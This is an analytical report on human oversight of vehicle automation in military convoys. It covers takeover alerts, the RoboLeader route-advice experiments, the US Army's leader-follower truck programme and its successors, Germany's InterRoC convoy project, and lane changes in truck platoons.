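A display could also adapt to the driver. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites earlier research in which alerts that responded to the driver's cognitive state improved takeovers. The vehicle might show more detail to someone who has been reading a tablet and less to someone watching the road. If it misjudged the driver's state, the driver would get too much or too little information, which is usually less dangerous than wrong advice about who should drive.

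### When the nudge is wrong

A nudge to leave the automation on can cause the crash that a takeover would have prevented. Suppose a driver is about to take over on a stretch where the software expects the automation to lose 0.5 points and the driver 2. If the estimate is right, a successful nudge saves 1.5 points. If the driver has seen a stopped vehicle that the sensors missed, the same nudge leads to a collision, which cost 50 points in the Army's simulator. When q is the proportion of such takeovers that the driver makes because of a missed hazard, the nudge does more good than harm only if:

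(1 − q) × 1.5 > q × 50

This holds while q is below about 3%. For a collision with a pedestrian, which carried a 100-point penalty, the limit is about 1.5%. Drivers who suddenly take over have often seen something, so the true proportion could easily be higher.

A nudge to take over carries less risk of this kind because it directs the driver's attention to the road, though it may still cause a needless switch. An army could reasonably let the software recommend takeovers but never discourage them. To reduce needless takeovers, it could try displaying information and leaving the decision to the driver.

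Drnec and colleagues report that frequent false alarms also make people spend valuable time checking each alert before they respond. They cite research in which people spent too much time monitoring the automation when fewer than 75% of alerts were correct. If half of the alerts based on Ayoub and colleagues' model were wrong, their accuracy would be well below 75%, although a real system could combine the model with other information.

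Accurate alerts can also cause problems, because people come to assume that all is well when no alert sounds. Zhang's drivers did something similar when they waited for a takeover request that never came. Drnec and colleagues suggest that in high-risk settings it may be better to make an alarm more sensitive, so that it misses fewer critical cases. This would also produce more false alarms, and drivers who have checked a dozen of them may respond slowly to a real one.

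### What the sensors record about the driver

Jeevanandam and Jain's participants wore a heart rate monitor, a skin conductance sensor, a cap that measured brain activity with infrared light, and eye-tracking glasses. The researchers did not use this data in their model, but they plan to test whether less disruptive measurements, such as eye tracking and heart rate, could replace the repeated questions about trust. That would make the system more convenient for drivers, but it would also record them continuously, whereas a driver can decline to answer a question.

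Soldiers usually cannot refuse a job that records them, and the people who decide on promotions might want the data. A commander could read a personal risk threshold as a measure of courage, or a racing heart as a sign that someone is unfit to drive. The signals support neither conclusion because so many things affect them.

Jeevanandam and Jain's model could reduce this problem because it needs only 12 parameters, which the software can estimate from one person's driving. A truck could calculate them on board and delete the raw recordings at the end of the run, without sending anything to a central database. The army would still need a rule against using the parameters to assess soldiers. Otherwise, drivers would have reason to report the level of trust they thought their commander wanted, and the model would be fitted to false answers.

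## How much of the route decision should a convoy commander leave to software?

A convoy commander who accepts a bad route sends every vehicle down it, whereas a driver who leaves the automation on at the wrong moment endangers one truck and perhaps those behind it. The US Army Research Laboratory studied this kind of route decision with RoboLeader, a program that manages several vehicles for one operator. RoboLeader can keep the vehicles correctly spaced and propose a new route when it receives a report of a hazard. The experiments all took place in a simulator. Operators supervised the convoy on a screen while searching camera views for armed people and vehicles, and they did no steering.

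### Choosing, approving and vetoing

Suppose a convoy approaching a village receives a report of a roadside bomb. The commander could read the report and draw a new route without help. Software could propose a detour and wait for approval. Or it could announce a detour and send the convoy that way unless the commander objected within 15 seconds.

Researchers often place such arrangements on a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reproduces it. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person.

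| The commander's role | What happens if the commander does nothing | How acceptance can become automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a route unaided | The convoy stays on the planned route | The commander follows the original plan without rechecking it |
| Approves advice | The convoy stays on the planned route | The commander clicks "accept" out of habit |
| Vetoes an action | The convoy takes the detour | The commander is busy and the time runs out |

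Approval and veto both let the commander stop any detour, but they differ when the commander is busy talking on the radio or watching a crowd. Under a veto, the detour goes ahead if the commander says nothing, whereas approval requires someone to click. After fifty sensible suggestions, though, that person may click without thinking. Choosing without software doesn't remove the problem, because staying on the original route means accepting the advice of whoever planned it hours earlier.

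Rebensky and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruff and others (2002) in which people supervising drones performed best when the software asked for their consent before acting. Manual control did not reduce their workload. Software that acted unless they overrode it left them less aware of what was going on, which made it harder to step in when they had to.

### RoboLeader at three levels

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, tested RoboLeader with 30 people from the Orlando area, whose average age was 25. Each acted as a vehicle commander in charge of a drone, an uncrewed ground vehicle and the crewed vehicle they were supposedly riding in. The uncrewed ground vehicle drove about 50 metres ahead of the crewed one, whereas the crewed vehicle usually leads in a leader-follower convoy.

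Everyone completed three missions, designed to take 25 to 40 minutes each, through a simulated town. Fires, roadblocks and intelligence reports made route changes necessary. The missions differed in what RoboLeader did:

- In the manual mission, the operator kept the spacing by pausing and restarting vehicles, and redrew the route by moving points on a map. There was no software decision to veto.
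- In the "Semi-Autonomous" mission, RoboLeader kept the spacing without asking. The operator still made every route change.
- In the "Fully Autonomous" mission, RoboLeader kept the spacing and also proposed route changes. The operator could accept a proposal, or reject it and edit the route.

RoboLeader could not change the route by itself in any of the missions, so even the "Fully Autonomous" mission was only at level 5 for route decisions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about what happens when a commander has only a veto.

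| Average result | Manual | Automatic spacing | Automatic spacing and route advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 69 | 55 | 47 |

Operators found significantly more threats with RoboLeader than without it, but the whole improvement came with automatic spacing, and adding route advice did not increase it. The eye-tracking results probably explain why. Operators spent 37% of the manual mission looking at the map, where they had to manage the spacing, and 19% when RoboLeader managed it for them. Adding route advice only reduced this to 18%, so it freed almost no extra time for watching the cameras.

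Route advice made the work feel easier, with a significant drop in workload from 55 to 47. Wright and colleagues did not score the routes people chose, so it is unknown whether the advice led to better ones. They also did not measure how often people accepted bad advice.

The questions about the situation tested situation awareness, or knowing what is happening nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Wright and colleagues conclude that RoboLeader improved it, but the differences between missions were not significant (p = 0.43). Each mission had only five questions, so the gain of about six percentage points is less than a third of one correct answer.

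### Did skilled operators need less help?

Wright and colleagues also divided the operators into two groups of 15 by their scores on a test of spatial orientation, the ability to work out directions from a map and a camera view. In the manual mission, the stronger group answered 84% of the situation questions correctly and the weaker group 57%. With RoboLeader, the weaker group did nearly as well as the stronger group, whose score did not improve.

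At finding threats, however, the weaker group improved with each addition to RoboLeader's role. The stronger group did best with automatic spacing alone, then fell back to the weaker group's level when RoboLeader also advised on routes. Wright and colleagues suggest that skilled operators may have disengaged because the remaining work no longer held their attention. They also suggest that there may be a best level of assistance, beyond which some people do worse.

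This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. Although the two groups responded differently to the three levels (p = 0.03), Wright and colleagues do not report a separate test of the stronger group's decline. They also examined several other traits, which increases the chance of finding a pattern like this by luck. An army would need a larger trial before withholding route advice from its best map-readers.

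The thirteen operators who played action video games at least weekly answered more of the situation questions correctly than the others, mainly in the manual mission and the one with route advice. They also looked more often at the views from the drone and the uncrewed ground vehicle. They may have learned to scan a crowded display from games, which would mean that other operators could learn it too. But the game-like simulator may also have given them an advantage that they would not have in a real convoy.

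### Catching wrong advice

A commander's approval is useful only if the commander rejects bad suggestions. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, using two experiments with a similar three-vehicle convoy. They analysed data from 60 people in each experiment, mostly in their early twenties, with 20 assigned to each of three displays. The first display gave only RoboLeader's recommendation. The second added the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third also gave how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the report.

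Each operator completed three half-hour missions and received six suggestions in each. Of the 18 suggestions, 12 were right and six were wrong. A suggestion was wrong when messages from headquarters showed that the original route was safe after all, for instance because a hazard had cleared. The operators always had enough information to catch the error, but they had to connect the messages with the suggestion while also looking for threats and answering questions from headquarters.

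In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the original route only. People who saw no reason for the advice accepted 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions on average, and those who saw both the reason and the age of the report accepted 2.65. Those who saw only the reason accepted 1.14, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Eight people accepted every wrong suggestion, and six of them had seen no reasons.

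The reason contained only information already on the map, but it may have helped by naming the hazard when operators had to decide. An operator who reads "possible roadside bomb" is more likely to remember that headquarters has just reported the bomb cleared than one who reads only that the route should change.

Accepting wrong advice was also a less serious mistake than it sounds. The researchers had told everyone that the alternative was at least as safe as the original route, so taking every detour would never have put the convoy in more danger. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that operators in this experiment had no strong reason to reject a suggestion. This cannot explain why the three displays produced different results, since everyone had the same instructions, but it makes operators look less careless for having a 54% acceptance rate when they were given no reasons.

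### More information, different mistakes

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the proposed detour. The displays that gave reasons listed all these hazards and marked how heavily RoboLeader had weighed each one. The next table converts the average errors in both experiments into percentages. The last column subtracts the percentage of wrong advice accepted from the percentage of right advice accepted. Someone who accepted all advice would score 0, and someone who made no mistakes would score 100.

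| Hazards on map | Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route | No reason | 93% | 54% | 39 |
| Original route | Reason | 91% | 19% | 72 |
| Original route | Reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 50 |
| Both routes | No reason | 69% | 17% | 52 |
| Both routes | Reason | 68% | 15% | 53 |
| Both routes | Reason and age of report | 74% | 25% | 49 |

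More explanation did not always help. When operators knew only about the original route, a short reason made them much better at telling right advice from wrong, but adding the age of the report removed about two-thirds of that gain. When they could see hazards on both routes, the display made no significant difference.

Operators who saw hazards on both routes accepted much less wrong advice, but they also rejected far more of the right advice. Wright and colleagues point out that the map gave one piece of information about the original route and two about the detour. People may have turned down detours simply because they could see more things wrong with them. Much of the change was a general reluctance to leave the original route, so a planner should not conclude from the drop in wrong advice accepted alone that the fuller map had cured complacency.

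An operator who approved every RoboLeader suggestion would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18. Operators in the second experiment averaged between 13.2 and 13.4, little more than one extra correct decision over three missions. The best group in the first experiment averaged 15.7. Neither experiment included people who chose routes without RoboLeader, so the results don't show whether reviewing its advice works better than planning unaided.

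The people who reviewed the advice best also trusted it least. In the first experiment, average trust on a scale from 12 to 84 was 54.4 among those who saw only the reason and 61.6 among those who also saw the age of the report, a significant difference. An army that chose a display by asking soldiers which one they trusted most could easily end up with one that helps them less in reviewing the advice.

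Operators also had more time to think than a commander might. If they had not acknowledged a suggestion within 15 seconds, the convoy would have continued on its original route, but everyone responded in time. The simulation then paused until they decided. Decisions took about 8 seconds on average in the first experiment and 11 to 13 seconds in the second. At 40 km/h, a convoy covers more than 120 metres in 11 seconds, so it could pass the turning before the commander decided.

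### Careless or overloaded?

An operator who accepts wrong advice may have approved it without thinking, or may have considered the evidence and misjudged it. Wright, Chen and colleagues used eye movements and responses to tell these apart in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017). They conclude that people who saw no reasons for the advice were probably complacent, while those who saw the most information were more likely overwhelmed by it.

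The workload ratings from the first convoy experiment do not fit the second half of that conclusion very well. People who saw the age of the report rated their time pressure at 46 out of 100, compared with 62 for those who saw only the reason. They were also less frustrated. Overwhelmed people would probably have given higher ratings.

The age of the report may have misled them instead. Operators got no explanation of how to use it, and Wright and colleagues accept that it may have seemed ambiguous. An operator who read that a bomb report was only an hour old might have taken this as confirmation that the bomb was still there, even though headquarters had since declared the road safe. If so, it would be better to keep showing the age, put the two reports together with the newer one on top, and train commanders to compare them.

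Individual differences also mattered, mainly in the second experiment. People with less working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, accepted more wrong advice. People whose questionnaire answers suggested they tend to be complacent about automation made fewer correct route decisions. Both links were modest, too weak to decide who should command a convoy. The researchers also excluded five recruits who fell asleep during their sessions, so the samples left out the least attentive people.

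### How far the findings extend

Other Army research has found a clearer benefit from explanation. In a series of experiments described in Military Embedded Systems, people were better at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones when the software showed more of its plans and reasoning. The content of an explanation probably matters more than its length. A projected outcome, such as "this detour adds 20 minutes", is easier to use than an unexplained number of hours.

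Explanation also cannot make up for software that is often wrong. The U.S. Army article *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* takes its title from the lesson the Army drew from a later simulation, in which people watched a small robot working with an infantry squad. RoboLeader's advice was wrong a third of the time, which gave operators regular practice at catching errors. A commander whose software erred once in a hundred suggestions would have far fewer errors to catch but might be much less prepared for them.

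No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to replicate the RoboLeader convoy experiments. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* describes the same task with the same 66% reliability, but it is a conference paper on the first experiment and adds no independent evidence. The finding that a short reason helps therefore depends on one experiment with 20 people per display, none of whom faced the consequences of a bad route.

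### What should happen if the commander does not answer?

Some suggestions will arrive when the commander is too busy to look at them, so someone has to choose a default in advance. Let p be the probability that a suggested detour is right, M the cost of missing a detour that the convoy needed, and D the cost of taking one that it did not need. Taking the detour by default is better when:

p × M > (1 − p) × D

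RoboLeader's reliability is about two-thirds, so this holds whenever M is more than half of D. If the original road may be mined and the alternative is a safe road that takes ten minutes longer, M is far greater than D, and a veto is the better arrangement. If the suspected hazard is a traffic jam and the detour crosses ground that nobody has checked for mines, D is far greater than M, and the convoy should stay on its route until the commander approves the change.

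The calculation assumes that the software has accurate information about the detour. A single setting for all suggestions would be wrong in one of these cases, but a system that sometimes waited for approval and sometimes acted unless vetoed could be worse if it didn't make the difference obvious. A commander might leave a suggestion unanswered, expecting the convoy to stay on its route, and then find that the trucks had already turned.

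Setting limits before departure would avoid some of these rushed decisions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork with AI agents in a biology laboratory, uses the term "steering" for when people define the task, permissions and constraints before the software acts. A convoy commander could rule out unchecked roads and weak bridges, and allow automatic detours of up to five kilometres on roads a patrol had cleared that morning.

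Data & Society also argue that effective oversight requires knowing what a system can and cannot do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over it and time to intervene. A 15-second veto provides control, but a commander who does not know why the software selected a turn, or which reports it has missed, has little basis for using the veto. This matters less for spacing between vehicles, because a slightly wrong gap is easy to see and correct. After a wrong turn onto a narrow road, the lead vehicle may be unable to back out with a column of trucks behind it.

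## What happened when army units used leader-follower trucks?

The US Army fitted a truck company with leader-follower kits, had its soldiers train with them for about three years, and then paid to have the kits removed and the trucks made ordinary again. The programme, Expedient Leader Follower, gave engineers a long list of what soldiers needed from automated trucks. The Army has published very little about how well the trucks drove.

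### Equipping a truck company

Breaking Defense's *Army Wants 70 Self-Driving Supply Trucks By 2020* (2018) describes the original plan. Contractors would convert 10 trucks for safety tests in 2019 and another 60 for two transportation companies in 2020. The truck was Oshkosh's Palletized Load System, a heavy truck that can lift its own cargo platform on and off. Robotic Research supplied the sensors and software, and Oshkosh the electronic controls. The Army had not decided whether the followers would carry anyone. Soldiers might sit in them, either ready to take over or free to watch for ambushes while the truck drove. The two transportation companies were supposed to help settle the question.

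Most of the trucks went to the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The company has 60 trucks, in squads of ten, and Johnson and colleagues write that the Army began a yearlong demonstration in September 2020 by equipping all of them with the leader-follower system. By late 2021 there were 80 equipped trucks in all, according to Military Times, and soldiers had ridden along for at least 2,000 "unmanned" miles (3,200 km). "Unmanned" here seems to mean that the automation was driving, since soldiers were on board.

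Johnson, who commanded the company, and two co-authors expected the Army to have six fully equipped companies like it from fiscal year 2023, but the Army closed the programme that year.

### Four followers or nine?

Military Times reported that the soldiers typically ran one crewed truck with nine followers. Johnson and colleagues, writing at about the same time, give four followers as the current capability and nine as a goal for the 2030s. Four is the better figure for what the company did in 2021, because it comes from the company's own commander and because the article explains where the nine came from. A full squad is one lead truck and nine followers.

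The figure of nine followers had also been in the Army's publicity from the start. *Army autonomous vehicles dedicated to 88M fallen Soldiers* (Aliotta, 2019) described up to nine followers under a single operator in the lead vehicle, so a reporter could easily have mistaken the design limit for normal practice. Other figures probably come from other trials. The head of the Army's ground vehicle robotics told GPS World that three unmanned trucks normally followed a human driver. According to *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* (Tadjdeh, 2022), a Robotic Research executive said the usual convoy had seven or eight vehicles.

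The difference between four and nine affects crew savings less than it might seem. The table is based on an assumed company of 60 trucks, with two soldiers in each crewed truck and none in the followers, gaps of 200 metres and a speed of 40 km/h.

| Followers per lead truck | Soldiers driving or commanding trucks | Distance from leader to last follower | Delay before last follower reaches the same point |
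|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 3 | 30 | 600 m | 54 s |
| 4 | 24 | 800 m | 72 s |
| 9 | 12 | 1,800 m | 162 s |

Giving each crew four followers instead of none frees 96 soldiers. Increasing the number from four to nine frees only 12 more, and it more than doubles the length of road behind each crew. Each crew also has more trucks that might need help at the same time. If the Army keeps a soldier in every follower for safety, neither ratio frees many soldiers.

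### When a follower could not go on

When a follower truck came to a broken-down vehicle or other obstacle, a soldier had to drive the truck around it, either from the cab or remotely using the truck's cameras.

How often this happened would have depended a good deal on false alarms. An off-road truck has to avoid rocks and shell holes without stopping for every patch of tall grass, low branch or cloud of dust, according to the 2018 Breaking Defense article. Alberto Lacaze, Robotic Research's president, said people would remain better than machines for the foreseeable future at judging whether a truck could safely brush past a branch. Every needless stop requires a soldier's attention and holds up the trucks behind.

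In ordinary traffic, the followers could not handle stop signs or left turns on their own. With four followers 200 metres apart, the last one reaches a junction more than a minute after the lead driver judged it clear. Soldiers can hold back other vehicles on a closed training area, but on a public road somebody has to guard the junction until the whole column has passed, or each follower needs a driver.

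Lacaze nevertheless described a truck with an empty cab as "basically an SAE Level 5", meaning it could drive itself anywhere a person could, but the Fort Polk trucks were far less capable than that.

### What the soldiers changed

Once a month the company went on a three-to-five-day training mission and then reported back to the engineers. Some soldiers wanted grid lines on the remote-driving cameras to help them judge where the truck was relative to its surroundings, and they had the grid lines 90 days later.

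Maj. Benjamin Hormann, the programme's project officer, told Tadjdeh that engineers normally updated the software every 90 days using soldiers' feedback. Engineers tried new versions first, at Camp Grayling in Michigan, and one of them explained in *New Autonomous Technologies at Camp Grayling Greatly Reduce Risks* (Thomas, 2021) that they did not want soldiers "dealing with software bugs" during an evaluation.

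Several later additions had little to do with driving along a road. One let the trucks form a column on a user's order, or park in a line at the end of a run. Another let a convoy with trailers reverse. Previously, a soldier had to get out and put a locking pin into the trailer's turntable, which was inconvenient in a depot and could be fatal under fire. Lacaze called it "potentially life-threatening" if an automated platoon could not get itself out of a dangerous situation, according to I-Connect007's *Robotic Research Demonstrates Reverse-Capable Platooning for US Army Ground Autonomy Program*. The company demonstrated reversing with three trucks.

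The Army's convoy simulator would not have revealed any of this, because its driver never had to assemble a column, park it or back it out of a blocked road.

### How well did the trucks drive?

The Army does not appear to have published how often soldiers in the 41st intervened, how often the equipment failed, how demanding the work was or how much the soldiers trusted the trucks. Almost all the public information comes from programme staff and contractors. Johnson and colleagues write that the trucks had proved able to drive on any surface and in any conditions, as if each had a full crew, but they give no test figures. They also say that a team at Fort Polk was collecting data to revise the Army's doctrine and training.

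Wakefield (2021), in *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability*, reports that a software upgrade was also undergoing formal safety testing at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. This does not show whether the upgrade passed.

The mileage is the closest thing to a result, but it is weak evidence. Suppose the 2,000 miles are truck-miles and included no serious failures, which nobody has claimed. If failures come at random, a true rate of one every 670 miles would still produce no failures over that distance about 5% of the time, so the record could not rule out that rate with much confidence. A convoy of four followers on a 100-mile run covers 400 automated truck-miles, so at that rate it would average about six failures in every ten runs.

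Hormann told Tadjdeh that the Army also completed more than 3,000 miles of robotic testing at an exercise in Yuma, Arizona, in 2021. But those miles were spread over three types of vehicle and two versions of the software, and again there is no count of interventions for them.

Frequent updates make the mileage harder to use, because miles driven on last year's software are poor evidence about this year's. Lacaze complained to GPS World that after a change to the automation, government testers wanted hundreds of thousands of miles before they would approve it. Even if the 41st had driven all of its 2,000 miles in one year, it would have needed 50 years at that rate to reach 100,000. I suspect the conflict between updating and testing will outlast the programme, because letting engineers change the software every three months gives soldiers better trucks but leaves testers with weaker evidence.

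Staff did admit some limits. In early 2022 Hormann still listed reliability and a tougher system among the things to improve. The Robotic Research executive thought the basic software was nearly ready to deploy but accepted that the sensors needed hardening. Luber and Navas (2025), in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, go further, writing that the Army's prototypes proved unmanned convoys feasible. That is fair if "feasible" means that followers can complete a run. But their recommendation to field hundreds of autonomous vehicles by fiscal year 2028 needs evidence that a company could depend on the vehicles every day, and completing a run doesn't establish that.

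### The Marine Corps experiment

An earlier Marine Corps project was better designed to answer such questions. *Achieving integrated convoys* (Silver, Fischer and colleagues, 2013) describes how Oshkosh and the National Robotics Engineering Center automated two standard cargo trucks so that they could join a convoy of crewed ones. The sponsors hypothesized that automated trucks would keep Marines further from bombs and ambushes, and that one operator could control several trucks.

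The engineers built an interface, a training course and a convoy simulator. They then trained novice operators on the course and observed the trucks in various convoy scenarios, comparing them directly with a fully crewed convoy. The public record of the 41st has no such comparison, so nobody can tell whether the automation or a bad road made a run slow.

The experiment had only two automated trucks, so it provides little evidence about how many trucks one person can supervise. Claims about one operator supervising nine followers need a separate test, especially for the case where a second truck stops while the operator is still steering the first.

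### What soldiers have to do besides drive

When a truck stops in a real convoy, someone has to go and get it, whereas in a simulator the trial ends or the experimenter resets the vehicle. If the last of four followers stops 800 metres behind the leader, one of the only two soldiers in the lead truck needs nearly ten minutes to reach it, walking at 5 km/h. Driving the truck remotely is much faster if an obstacle stopped it, but won't help with a burst tyre or a dead engine. Conventional convoys typically include a wrecker for these breakdowns, and an automated convoy would still need the wrecker and its crew.

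Replacing a lead truck that has broken down also takes people. Any equipped truck can lead, but if the next truck has no one in it, someone has to authorise the change remotely or climb in.

Security takes more people than driving does. Every fourth or fifth truck in a military convoy may carry a mounted gun, and Military Times notes that soldiers had to protect the unarmed robotic trucks. Empty cabs also leave fewer people to watch for threats. The 2018 Breaking Defense article lists some signs of a bomb or ambush that people are better at noticing, such as loose rubbish by the road, trodden grass or freshly dug earth. Ten trucks with two soldiers each have 20 people who might see one of these signs. If nine of the trucks are empty followers, the convoy has only two people, and one of them is driving.

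Running four unmanned trucks behind each crewed one would remove 80% of the truck crews, but RAND expects a convoy with unmanned followers to put only 37% fewer soldiers at risk. The need for escorts may explain the difference, since many of the soldiers still at risk are presumably in gun trucks and other vehicles that keep their crews.

A follower that has already received the trail can keep driving when the radio link fails, and it can follow the truck ahead by sight if its position data are poor. It can also drive for a while without satellite signals. Lacaze told Breaking Defense that the trucks' inertial navigation drifted by about 10 centimetres in 100 metres, and that one landmark per mile would be enough to correct it in most areas. If the error grows in proportion to distance, it reaches 1.6 metres after a mile. That might be accurate enough for a wide track, but it would not keep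 a truck within one tyre width of the leader's path on a road cleared of mines.

Remote driving has no such backup, because it stops working when the link is lost. A follower with no one aboard can therefore continue along a clear road after losing its link, but if it meets an obstacle it can't pass, someone has to go to it to help. Jamming is most likely near the enemy, where walking back to the truck is also most dangerous. Robotic Research was working on "safe harbor" functions, which set in advance what a truck should do after an attack or a sensor failure. A commander would have to choose those settings carefully, because stopping makes sense after a sensor failure but is often a bad response to an ambush.

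Maintenance is the least documented part of the units' experience with these trucks. There are no public figures on how many of the 60 trucks were fit to run in robotic mode on a given day, which is one of the first things a transport planner would want to know. The kit cannot work with hydraulic brakes or throttles. The Army put the same hardware on leaders and followers to avoid maintaining different software for each. The company trained some of its own soldiers to instruct the others, which kept skills up through the year.

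### Why the Army ended the programme

In 2023 the Army gave Oshkosh and Robotic Research contracts to wind the work down, and the technology would not go into production. An Army spokeswoman said winding down meant "returning the vehicle fleet back to a non-robotic truck", according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*. Robotic Research had received $53.1 million for the last 60 months of work.

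The Army's stated reason was that it could now buy what it had been trying to develop. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) quotes the product manager, Kent Shea, who argued that suitable commercial technology existed and that buying it would let the Army modernise at the pace of industry. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys from commercial firms, also pointed to private-sector progress in uncrewed vehicles.

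This is plausible, because companies had spent far more on self-driving vehicles than the Army had, and an army that owns its software has to keep paying to update it. But companies had worked mostly on marked roads, where the Army's problem is easiest. Johnson and colleagues had defended the military kit in 2021 because its software could handle off-road driving that commercial systems could not.

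These explanations don't show whether the trucks at Fort Polk worked well. The Army neither announced that they had failed nor released results showing that they had succeeded. The closure came from a change of supplier, so it doesn't prove that leader-follower driving doesn't work.

### The successor

The replacement is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). The Defense Innovation Unit ran the competition for it, called the Ground Expeditionary Autonomy Retrofit System (GEARS), to find companies that could convert up to six vehicles within a year and 50 or more within 30 months. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Navigation Kits*, a panel picked Carnegie Robotics, Neya Systems and Robotic Research, which later became Forterra, from 51 contenders.

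Their agreements in December 2023 were worth $14.8 million and covered four prototypes each. According to Higgins, up to two companies would then go on to formal Army testing, each adding two prototypes. The winner would build another 35, for a total of 41 trucks, which would be enough for a first unit but fewer than the 41st had already been using.

By February 2025 the Army had narrowed the competition to Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, and Breaking Defense reported that month that soldiers of the 3rd Infantry Division would try the prototypes. The Army then hoped to field the system within 12 to 18 months, but warned that a stalled defence budget could extend this to 24 months. Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* later reported a target of early fiscal year 2028. After choosing Carnegie Robotics, the Army aimed for the middle of fiscal year 2027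 (about March 2027), but the target has changed so often that this date is uncertain.

Forterra, the company with the longest record in the Army's own convoys, lost and will not supply the next ones. The new suppliers may have to learn some of what soldiers had already taught Forterra.

In June 2026 Army Contracting Command (2026) asked Carnegie Robotics for a proposal for a ten-year production contract. As of early December there is no public indication that the Army has signed the contract. The Army is arranging production before a full unit has received its prototypes, which saves time if the prototypes work. If the first unit finds serious faults, it will matter a great deal whether the contract lets the Army hold back orders until Carnegie Robotics has fixed them.

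The Army is also looking at smaller vehicles for the same job. In August 2026 it picked five companies, including Carnegie Robotics, to develop medium-sized robots that deliver supplies along high-risk routes, according to *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT* (Molinelli, 2026).

A trial that began in November 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, and is also planned for Fort Hood, Texas, differs from these programmes because it uses ordinary cars and vans to carry people and supplies around a base. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, describes how human drivers at Fort Benning first map approved routes, after which the vehicles drive themselves with a safety driver on board. They need no lead vehicle because the map provides some of the guidance a leader would. A supply convoy can't rely on such a map because a bridge on the route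 may have been destroyed overnight.

### Germany's electronic drawbar

The German armed forces are funding their own leader-follower system through a research project called InterRoC (Interoperable Robotic Convoy). Earlier work put automation kits into two logistics vehicles, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Cooperative & Highly Automated Convoy Driving*. In June 2026, the drone maker Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck joined the project with a kit for Mercedes-Benz Arocs trucks. One crewed truck guides several uncrewed ones along its route as if towing them, which the partners call an electronic drawbar.

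The target for 2027 is to certify the German convoys for road traffic, though some reports say the German army will use them from that year. Grosswald's *Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck Join the Bundeswehr's InterRoC Convoy Project* describes a development and test task with no supply order, and Quantum Systems would not disclose how many trucks it will convert.

Even so, certification is a demanding goal, because the followers must overcome the weakness that kept the Fort Polk trucks off public roads. Auto24's *Європа на порозі нового покоління роботизації військової логістики*, a Ukrainian report on the project, lists road signs and other road users among the things the followers must recognise. They must also cope off-road. Germany has a practical reason to insist on certification, because supplies crossing the country, which Quantum Systems (2026) refers to as a logistics hub, would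 travel largely on roads full of civilian traffic.

The German plan also gives the convoy commander reconnaissance drones, controlled through the same software as the trucks, to look for threats along the route. The drones could make up for some of the observation lost when the cabs are empty. But the commander would have to monitor them as well as a column of driverless trucks, and the project will have to show that one person can manage both. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, describes standard test cases for judging such a convoy's performance, safety and usability. Results from these tests, if the project publishes them, would fill a gap left by three years at Fort Polk.

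## What must a lead driver and automated followers know about each other?

A driver who leads automated trucks on a public road needs to know whether each of them has room to copy the next manoeuvre, and the followers' software needs advance notice of it. The lead driver decides for every truck in the column, but cannot feel a follower's tyres slip or its trailer sway, and sees only part of the column in the mirrors.

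In China, the truck maker SANY and the self-driving company Pony.ai have developed a convoy of one human-driven truck and four automated ones. The driver has to drive the lead truck and supervise the convoy at the same time, although Trans.info's *One driver, five trucks* describes the job as changing from driving one truck to supervising a convoy.

### A lane change with a car in the gap

Suppose this convoy is travelling at 90 km/h, with 25 metres (one second) between trucks, and catches up with a slow tractor. With 16.5-metre trucks, the column is about 180 metres long. The lead driver sees an 80-metre space in the next lane, enough for one truck, and moves over. Before the second truck can follow, a car in that lane closes up behind the leader and fills the space. The second truck is now heading for the tractor with no leader in front of it. If it retraced the leader's path, it could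 hit the car.

The trucks could instead move over together, but the driver would have to wait until there was a space longer than the whole column. *Facilitating Cooperative and Distributed Multi-Vehicle Lane Change Maneuvers* (2023) proposes a "facilitator" that makes room for a platoon, which worked better in simulation than waiting for a space to appear. The default rules in *OpenCDA* (2021), a simulation framework for cooperative driving, avoid the problem by forbidding the leader to overtake, which here would leave five trucks stuck behind a tractor.

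To change lanes safely, the lead driver has to announce the move before making it. The turn signal shows the direction, and the lead truck can transmit its intended speed and timing by radio. Each follower then has to report whether the space beside it is free. The driver has no time to study four camera feeds, so a display should reduce the reports to something like "clear" or "truck 3 blocked".

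The truck behind the gap also has to detect the car early. *A Learning-based Stochastic MPC Design for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2018) uses the data that nearby vehicles broadcast to estimate how likely one is to cut in, so that the follower can adjust its gap in time. This method would not work for a car that broadcasts nothing, so followers also need sensors that watch the neighbouring lanes. Trucks further back need to receive information about the cut-in too. *Cross-Platform Simulation Architecture with application to truck platooning impact assessment* (2021) describes a simulation for ENSEMBLE, a project on platoons of different truck brands, in which a car cut in behind the lead truck and every truck behind the car had to adjust its speed.

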